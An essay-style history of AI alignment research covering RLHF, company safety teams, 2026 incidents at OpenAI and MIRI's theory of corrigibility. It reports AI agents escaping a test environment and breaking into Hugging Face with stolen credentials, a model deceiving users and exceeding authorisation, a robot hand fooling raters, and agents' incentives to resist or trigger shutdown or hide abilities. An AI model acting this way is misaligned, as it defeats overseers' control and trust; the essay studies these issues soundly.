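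None of these people has hidden their interest in the dangers of AI, but descriptions of their work often omit the term "AI safety". Hadfield-Menell's group has "alignment" in its name, and Transluce's stated mission is broad enough to fit almost any public-interest technology project. This is weak evidence that they reject the label, since LawZero's profile of Steinhardt also credits him with the field's "foundational research roadmap". CHAI uses the label freely but broadly. Its students have published at ACM FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, and one of them, Rachel Freedman, was a Rising Star in AI Ethics.

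Chinese universities also have alignment groups. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University developed Safe RLHF in 2023. Ordinary RLHF often uses a single score for both how helpful and how harmful an answer is. The Peking group had people judge the two separately and trained a separate model to predict each judgment. It then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping the predicted harm below a limit. The method extends earlier work on safe reinforcement learning, so one can explain it without mentioning LessWrong or effective altruism.

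### Bengio's laboratory and the new associations

Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, has proposed a bigger change than Russell to what researchers should build. He wants a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world and only estimates how likely statements are to be true, whereas Russell wants a machine that acts for people while it learns their preferences. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences.

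Such a system could serve as a guard on other AIs. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software blocks it if the probability is too high. This resembles Karnofsky's "tool AI" of 2012. A guard that reports a single probability largely avoids Yudkowsky's objection about plans too complicated to explain, but people then have to trust a number they may be unable to check. Companies still have a commercial reason to build agents, as Muehlhauser argued in 2012, so the proposal depends on their agreeing to use the guard.

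Academics now also have an association whose name joins the AI safety and AI ethics communities, which people usually contrast. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, with Russell as its president, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second there a year later. CHAI's own meetings have become similarly broad. Its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to Asilomar in June. The workshop's call for posters on "AI safety" lists AI ethics, AI governance and the societal effects of AI alongside assistance games and formal verification. AI safety has also become an ordinary doctoral subject at Berkeley, where the university's AI laboratory, BAIR (2026), lists it among its graduates' fields, alongside generative modelling and human-AI interaction.

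Money for this research increasingly comes from outside effective altruism. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, which came to the subject through effective altruism, knew of no other funder likely to give Russell's centre substantial support in the near future. In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety.

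## Alignment teams inside AI companies, 2015 to 2026

DeepMind's founders knew people who worried about superintelligence before their company had a product. One of them, Shane Legg, had spoken at the Singularity Summit, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he said he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. From about 2016, Legg built a safety team at the London company, which Google had bought in 2014. Its members included Jan Leike, who came after six months at the Future of Humanity Institute; Viktoriya Krakovna, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Rohin Shah, who joined later from Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

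OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. John Schulman was one of its founders, Dario Amodei came from Google in 2016, and Paul Christiano joined in 2017 and later led its language model alignment team. These three were half the people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano had also done mathematical work with MIRI. They belonged to the AI safety camp by intellectual lineage, although Google or OpenAI's donors paid their salaries.

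### Learning from comparisons

The two teams soon worked together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had three authors from OpenAI and three from DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg. They cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems* as sources of the concern that a machine's objective may differ from what people want. They also described their method as a special case of the Berkeley group's cooperative game, one in which the human can only state preferences. But learning from human ratings was an older idea, and many of the researchers who had developed it had no connection to the camp.

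Nobody knows how to write down a reward for scrambling an egg, but a person can easily recognise a well-scrambled one. The method therefore only requires people to recognise good behaviour. Its three parts run at the same time.

The agent acts in a simulated world, and the computer cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

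Second, a neural network learns to predict those choices. It assigns a reward to each moment, and the rewards in a clip add up to a total, *R*₁ for the first clip and *R*₂ for the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

exp(*R*₁) ÷ (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% if they are equal, 73% if the first is higher by 1, and 88% if the first is higher by 2. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, which lowers the 88% to about 84%.

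Training then adjusts the network's rewards to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. Ignoring the random answers, a network that gave the first clip 88% gets a penalty of about 0.13 if the person chose that clip and 2.13 if the person chose the other, so it learns most from choices to which it gave a low probability.

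Third, the agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise this predicted reward. As its behaviour changes, it produces new clips to compare. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked people to compare the pairs on which the networks' predictions differed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright, from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, but contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm supplied most of the feedback for the standard tests. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were less consistent, and in Qbert the agent trained on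 human feedback never got past the first level.

The learned reward could also go wrong. In one test, a program stood in for the person and gave all its feedback at the start of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept rallies going indefinitely. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More feedback during training would fix the Pong player, but the hand is a harder case because it fooled the person giving the feedback.

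### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI began applying the method to language models in 2019, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising text. By 2022 it was using the method to train a model to follow many kinds of instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several answers to the same request. A second model learned to predict these rankings, using the same formula as before. Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, while a penalty kept the model from straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

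The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT was more than a hundred times smaller. The extra training of the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, so alignment research could improve a company's product with little added computation. OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model for paying developers in January 2022, and in November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way. Christiano, Leike and Schulman all co-wrote the paper.

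Critics in the camp think this work sped up AI by making language models useful to the public. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that researchers could hardly study the harder problems before they had a basic method working. He also thought that delaying RLHF would have led people to underestimate the models, and that progress would then have been faster and more abrupt later. His first point is plausible but doesn't address the complaint about speed. The second can't be tested, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without ChatGPT's release in 2022.

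Companies still use human comparisons, but as one stage among several. Since late 2022 Anthropic has also had models judge answers against a written list of principles. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests. This has produced models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and safety teams monitor that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, lists more of this monitoring among its new safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It admits that the company cannot yet make these safety cases as rigorous as those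 in aviation or nuclear power.

### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Former colleagues and outside critics describe a bitter dispute with OpenAI's leaders over safety and commercial direction. Amodei's account is milder. He has said that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave with people you trust.

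Anthropic's founders included Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on preferences. Jaan Tallinn, who had donated to the Singularity Institute, led the first investment round. The company later hired Evan Hubinger from MIRI and Samuel Bowman from New York University, and Holden Karnofsky joined in 2025. No other company has drawn so heavily on the earlier lineages. Some of its staff have become rich enough to fund much of the rest of the field.

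Christiano also left OpenAI in 2021, but he founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. He later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind. The company gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and have it do most of the remaining work.

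The team could not test this on a superhuman machine, so it had a weaker model supervise a stronger one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, with many mistakes, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model. Had it merely copied that model, people would have little hope of supervising machines more capable than themselves. With a training rule that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The test was also easier in one respect than supervising a superhuman machine might be, because GPT-4 had no reason to mislead the weaker model.

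The team lasted less than a year. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, then reinstated him within days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that three board members focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats then. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He took a similar job at Anthropic the same month.

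Altman soon announced that he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). In June, current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asking for a "right to warn" the public about risks. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the dangers. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy, also gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. These accounts come from people who left, and those who stayed may have found the limits reasonable. But several of those who left described the same problem, and some gave up a great deal of money to go.

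### Whether company teams belong in the camp

These teams descend from the camp, but some of its members no longer want to count them as part of it. They argue that the teams speed up a dangerous industry and make it more respectable. MIRI's researchers add that the teams' methods would fail on a superintelligence. Defenders answer that researchers have to study the most capable models, which the companies have.

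The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made both cases at length when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained that he had investigated AI risk for the foundation for almost seven years and would now help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He believed that Anthropic itself might play an important part in such a catastrophe, and that a wiser world would not let any company try to build superintelligence yet.

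Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because he thought it probably did more good than harm. A frontier company can show its rivals good safety practices, study alarming behaviour in the newest models and tell governments about it with some authority. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noticed that this comparison also has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If the company has drained talent from nonprofits and governments, a world without it might have more safety research elsewhere.

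Carlsmith also argued that whether a company is harmful does not settle whether someone should work there. An employee usually adds a little to whatever the employer is doing, so working for a harmful company is harmful by default, but someone whose own work pushes the other way may still do good there. People are poor judges of whether they are the exception, particularly when they own shares. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. He and Anthropic also agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, though he expected informal pressure to remain.

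One reader called the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" that reached the opposite conclusion, and thought Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working against the company, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith had discussed restraints on AI development, and thought that insiders could support them by publishing evidence of danger. But he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would badly hurt it commercially, and he wished he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. This doubt is the weakest point in the defence of company teams, because slowing down is expensive.

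### Pauses and a cancelled release

The companies began to face such choices in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 18 August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might cross its threshold for critical hacking ability. It again stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

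On 28 September news came that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

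Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the cancellation but thought it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Rivals might also take advantage of any delay, though Anthropic put off its next training run in November. Jackson expected others to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt, and replied that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The cancellation is good evidence that a safety team could stop a product weeks from release. It is weaker evidence about the standard the team applied, since the British government's testers had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, attacked outside targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

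### The dismissal of three researchers

Within days, OpenAI also fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their careers show how freely people move between the camp's organizations. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At OpenAI, Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit the company had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

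OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

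Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in a public letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about a new model design whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own work. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had done it. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI's reason in her case was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

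Outsiders can't settle who is right while OpenAI keeps its evidence private, which it may have legitimate reasons to do. Both accounts could be partly true. According to the letter, the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written during it, so the researchers could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule that the company considered clear. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner from the superalignment team in 2024. The official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, but he says the company told him that it fired him, rather than warning him, because of a memo to the board about security.

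The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, to avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that colleagues who were unsure what was allowed would stop talking to outsiders. That would weaken the main argument for safety teams inside companies, which is that they can tell everyone else what the newest models do.

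## Mathematical theory and deep-learning alignment: one tradition or two, 2013 to 2026

While companies were learning to train models on human judgements, MIRI was trying to work out what program would reliably pursue a given goal in the real world. It thought this question had to be answered first, and nobody could answer it, even assuming unlimited computing power. MIRI's work on this from 2013 became known as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an idealised reasoning agent is and how its goals could be made safe.

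In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) did not want to leave safety to engineers and testing, because a machine smarter than its testers might find plans the testers never imagined, and one failure could be catastrophic. They therefore wanted to know exactly what problem such a machine should solve, and why a particular program would solve it. Work on the first question could begin at once, but the second had to wait for an actual program.

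Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of intelligence in general like the one Claude Shannon gave of an ideal chess player in 1950. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a move does not follow necessarily from the position, as a step in a calculation does. Shannon's ideal player searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of that search it is hard to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein also chose problems that people could not safely hand over to an AI. For example, people should not ask a machine that has a reason to deceive them to work out how to remove that reason.

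### The Löbian obstacle

One of these problems concerns a machine that builds a better machine. Suppose that an AI called A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a formal system *T*, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. A is considering whether to build B, which is much cleverer but also acts only on proofs in *T*. A cannot check all of B's actions in advance, because if it could, B would not be cleverer. It needs a general argument:

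1. B does something only if *T* proves that it is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So whatever B does is safe.

A can establish line 1 by inspecting B's program. To establish line 2, A would need *T* to prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" for every statement *P*, including 0 = 1. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if *T* proves this conditional for some *P*, then *T* also proves *P*, so *T* would prove that 0 = 1. If *T* is consistent, then, A cannot prove line 2 and cannot approve B in this way.

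The proof of the theorem is short. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*", and assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence *L* that refers to itself, so that *T* proves

*L* ↔ (□*L* → *P*)

*L* amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then *P*". Suppose that *T* proves *L*. Then *T* proves □*L* → *P*. It also proves □*L*, because it can verify its own proofs, so it proves *P*. This reasoning can take place inside *T*, so *T* proves □*L* → □*P*. Combined with the assumption that *T* proves □*P* → *P*, this gives □*L* → *P*, which is *L* again. So *T* proves *L* and therefore, as shown above, *P*.

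A reader of Nate Soares's 2013 guide, *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, suggested that A needs to show only that B will never act without a proof in *T*, which is just line 1. If A approved any machine that satisfies line 1, it would be trusting *T* in a way that its own rules do not justify.

A could instead use a stronger system, *T* plus an axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. A could then approve B, but B could approve only a machine with a system weaker than *T*, and the systems would keep getting weaker with each generation. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve an endless line of successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that they found two infinite sequences in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive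 power. MIRI regarded such results as partial solutions.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Imagine two programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. This is the kind of conditional that Löb's theorem covers, so such a proof exists. Christiano and several MIRI researchers published this result in 2014.

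Many AI researchers doubted that any of this would matter in practice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Soares and Fallenstein also expected real machines to reason with probabilities. They studied logic because it was a simple place to start, and noted that many of the same obstacles appear in early probabilistic logics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds these obstacles in standard logics of knowledge and belief too, so they are not limited to arithmetic, and offers two logics that avoid them. It is much less clear whether a neural network would ever run into them, since nobody trains one to require proofs.

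### Logical induction

MIRI had more success with uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. The digits of π are a matter of logic, so the reasoner should give a probability of 0 or 1 that a very distant digit is a 7. But anyone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a way to justify such answers. They treated probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement proves true. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit after another, a trader could sell those shares and make more and more money. The group required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum, and gave an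 algorithm that meets this condition.

The logical induction algorithm learns to give high probabilities to statements that fit a provable pattern, often long before anyone could prove them one by one. It also learns to trust its own future estimates, which avoids part of the Löbian obstacle. Like Shannon's complete chess tree, it is far too slow to use, but it gave MIRI the kind of theoretical ideal it had wanted for only one part of reasoning.

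### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Such an AI should also not deceive or manipulate them, should repair or report broken safety measures, and should build only machines that are corrigible too.

"Corrigibility" (2015) called for a machine with no incentive to resist correction, rather than one that had the incentive but was prevented from acting on it. It compared adding penalties for deception to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. It also questioned whether uncertainty about goals would be enough, a year before the Berkeley group based its off-switch game on that idea. In its example, a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants worked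 better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

To make the problem precise, they considered an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, but it should not prevent anyone from pressing it or cause them to. Any machines it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, it should do its job.

The simplest approach is to reward the agent for its work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the work is worth 100 points. If shutting down is worth 10, the agent has a reason to hide anything that might make people press the button. If shutting down is worth 200, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting both at 100 works only until the agent's prospects change, for example if it wins a lottery and then wants to stay on.

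Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a correction called utility indifference. Let *U*ₙ measure success at the job and *U*ₛ success at shutting down. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives

*U*ₛ + E[*U*ₙ | not pressed] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed]

where E means the expected value, given what the agent has done so far. The last term takes away what the agent expected to get from shutting down, and the middle term pays it what it expected to get from carrying on. The agent therefore expects the same total either way. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because by then it can affect only *U*ₛ.

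But the same correction makes the agent indifferent to whether it will be able to shut down properly. For example, if it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, adding a routine to stop the machines safely might lose it 1 of its 100 points. The formula compensates it for a botched shutdown, so it expects 99 points with the routine and 100 without it, whether or not anyone presses the button, and it therefore leaves the routine out.

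The agent also has an incentive to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected score given "not pressed" is then 10, so the formula gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. A more powerful agent could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

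Soares and colleagues concluded that even this small problem remained unsolved. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* stresses that their results follow directly from maximising expected utility and need no exotic assumptions about agents. The results are therefore hard to escape for a machine that maximises expected utility, but a trained neural network may not do so. Philosophers have since taken up the shutdown problem as a puzzle in decision theory.

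### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano shared MIRI's worry but disagreed about what to do first. In November 2016 he argued that people might build AGI by scaling up methods such as reinforcement learning, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI. His example was an organisation run by a reinforcement learner whose reward is profit. The learner might start by making cheaper widgets and later turn to influencing governments and extortion. Shareholders would benefit only while they controlled the learner's hardware or reward.

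Christiano thought prosaic alignment should be the field's largest focus. Researchers could already write code that might become a prosaic AGI, so they did not have to wait for a theory. Even if AGI required new ideas, it would probably use many existing techniques. AGI was also more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, which was when alignment work would be most urgent.

Some people at MIRI believed that nobody could align a prosaic AGI. Christiano answered that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because that requires ruling out every method anyone might find. If they were right, strong evidence would be valuable because it might persuade AI researchers to change course. He put the chance of prosaic AGI at only "more than 10%". The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks trained by methods he would have recognised, so his choice of what to study has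 held up well, although this does not show that anyone can align them.

MIRI also worked on machine learning. Taylor and colleagues at the institute (2016) described eight research areas for aligning advanced learning systems, drawing on Christiano's writing. But they required that a solution still work on much more capable systems, which ruled out any method that relied on the system not knowing some fact it could discover.

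In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave a 10% chance that MIRI's most abstract research would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if it matured. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He thought it was more promising to train machines to reason in ways people approve of. Soares replied that he hoped for the kind of help that probability theory already gives to machine learning, and did not expect to prove an AI safe line by line.

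### MIRI's failed project

From 2017 MIRI put its largest effort into a new project. It was looking for practical foundations, other than gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn), for an AI that people could align. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Outsiders can hardly judge, since MIRI kept most of the work private.

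The statement did not mean that agent foundations as a whole had failed. MIRI still supported Garrabrant's study of how to draw the line between an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

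The failure did not convert MIRI's leaders to prosaic alignment either, and they remained pessimistic about most proposals from elsewhere. But one of their researchers, Evan Hubinger, had spent much of 2020 comparing 11 such proposals.

### The argument of 2021 and 2022

In the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, which ended in February 2022, Yudkowsky and Soares argued at length with Christiano, Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. That June, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives many reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

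Christiano agreed with much of it. He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also thought that governments might respond badly and that many alignment projects avoided the central difficulties. He agreed that people must succeed on their first attempt with a system powerful enough to take over.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what people could learn before that attempt. Christiano accused Yudkowsky of sliding from "you must get it right first time" to "nothing you learn beforehand will help". Researchers can, for example, study weak AI systems that behave well only to deceive their trainers. Yudkowsky later commented on a theorist's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, restating that he did not believe people could solve the problem by adjusting systems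 too weak to be dangerous and hoping the good behaviour would carry over to strong ones. The review adds that nobody understands why deep learning generalises as well as it does, so nobody knows when it will stop doing so.

The value of early experiments depends partly on how suddenly AI abilities grow. Christiano expected AI to get gradually better at research, including alignment research, well before it could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky expected sharp jumps, partly by analogy with the evolution of humans from other primates.

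The review shows how progress could be smooth and still take people by surprise. Christiano had modelled AI progress as a hyperbola, a curve that rises smoothly but goes to infinity at a definite date. The review suggests that there may be two such curves, one for AI tools that help human researchers and another for AI designed to improve itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tools follow 1 ÷ (20 − *t*) and the self-improving AI follows 1 ÷ (10 × (12 − *t*)), where *t* is in years. The self-improving AI starts a sixth as capable as the tools and overtakes them shortly after year 11. Total ability does not jump at that point, but someone who had been tracking only the tools would expect almost nine more years before the curve went to infinity, when less than one remained.

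Yudkowsky also often imagined an AI that hides its abilities until it can win. Christiano replied that training would weed out systems that held back, because developers reward impressive results. This is a good argument about the tasks developers train a system on, but as the review points out, an AI could still fail on purpose at other tasks, where there is little training data. Christiano also expected people to be able to check an AI's alignment research, since checking work is usually much easier than doing it. The review doubts that this will help alignment keep pace with capabilities, because success may be much easier to specify in capabilities research.

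They even disagreed about what MIRI's failures showed. Yudkowsky took MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility as a sign that the idea was unworkable. Christiano thought it was weak evidence, since very few people had tried and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. Christiano seems right that a few years' work by a small group cannot show that a problem is insoluble. But this does not make a solution likely, and the review repeats Yudkowsky's argument, which Christiano did not answer, that a rocket whose designers have overlooked something important is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel.

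### Theory in 2026

MIRI turned to public campaigning in 2023, but others continued its mathematics. According to *Tiling Agents*, a list of posts on the subject, Abram Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he invited others to work on the tiling problem. One commenter asked whether researchers needed to overcome the Löbian obstacle. Developers might keep the top level of a learning algorithm fixed and let the AI improve only the levels below it. That would make the proofs easier, but it would not cover a machine that rewrites itself completely.

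Some of the newer work drops the idealised assumptions. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that does not know exactly what its future self will choose. An error in predicting that choice weakens the guarantee that the agent will not want to rewrite itself, but only by the size of the error. To be sure of tiling in the long run, the agent must reduce the error towards zero as it learns.

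Interest in self-improving machines has also become more practical. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the 2013 tiling paper alongside work on language models that fix software and carry out research. Amin, a Harvard computer scientist with a background in programming languages and software verification, proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a program should be allowed to modify itself only if each change comes with a proof. Language models that can write proofs make this more feasible than it was in 2013.

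### One tradition or two

The case for a single tradition is that the two sides share aims, people, a forum and a funder. Both want to stop very capable AI from pursuing goals that people did not intend, and both expect catastrophe if nobody succeeds. Christiano worked with both MIRI and OpenAI, and Filan (2021) introduces him as a research associate of Bostrom's institute too. In November 2018 the Alignment Forum republished his essay on prosaic alignment one day and a set of mathematical exercises by two MIRI researchers the next. Open Philanthropy funded both OpenAI and MIRI.

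Ideas have also moved between the two traditions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI's overview of agent foundations, cites the Berkeley group's cooperative game. In the other direction, Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that training a system for one goal could produce a system that pursues a different goal, performs well in training and later departs from the intended goal. People at AI companies now study this possibility in real models. MIRI had looked for a kind of "corrigibility" that would follow from a system's utility function, while Christiano used the word for an attitude that a system might learn from human feedback.

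The case for two traditions is that each side judges progress differently. MIRI wanted a precise description of the problem and a proof about it, and was not reassured when a system behaved well in tests. Company teams want a method that works on their current models, which they then try on stronger ones. A theorem about an agent too slow to run counts as progress for MIRI but may be of no use to a company team. *Critical review* calls the two camps "Poets" and "Prosers", but says that hardly anyone is a pure example of either.

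The names fit even their best-known representatives badly. Christiano's Alignment Research Center has tried to formalize arguments that fall short of proof, and the review accuses him of repeating MIRI's old mistake of treating formal proof as a model for reasoning in general. Yudkowsky rejected the name "Poet" because he does not expect theory to save anyone either. He wants humanity to stop and make people more intelligent before trying again.

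On balance, this looks like one tradition with two research programmes. Christiano and Yudkowsky could argue point by point because they had the same disaster in mind. They did not share that concern with a researcher like Yarin Gal, who used neural networks every day and wrote about safety without mentioning extinction. But their disagreement over evidence has serious practical consequences. A company that tests its models carefully and fixes the problems it finds could gradually persuade Christiano that it is making progress, while Yudkowsky would say that it had learned about the wrong systems.

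## AI governance research and its longtermist origins, 2013 to 2026

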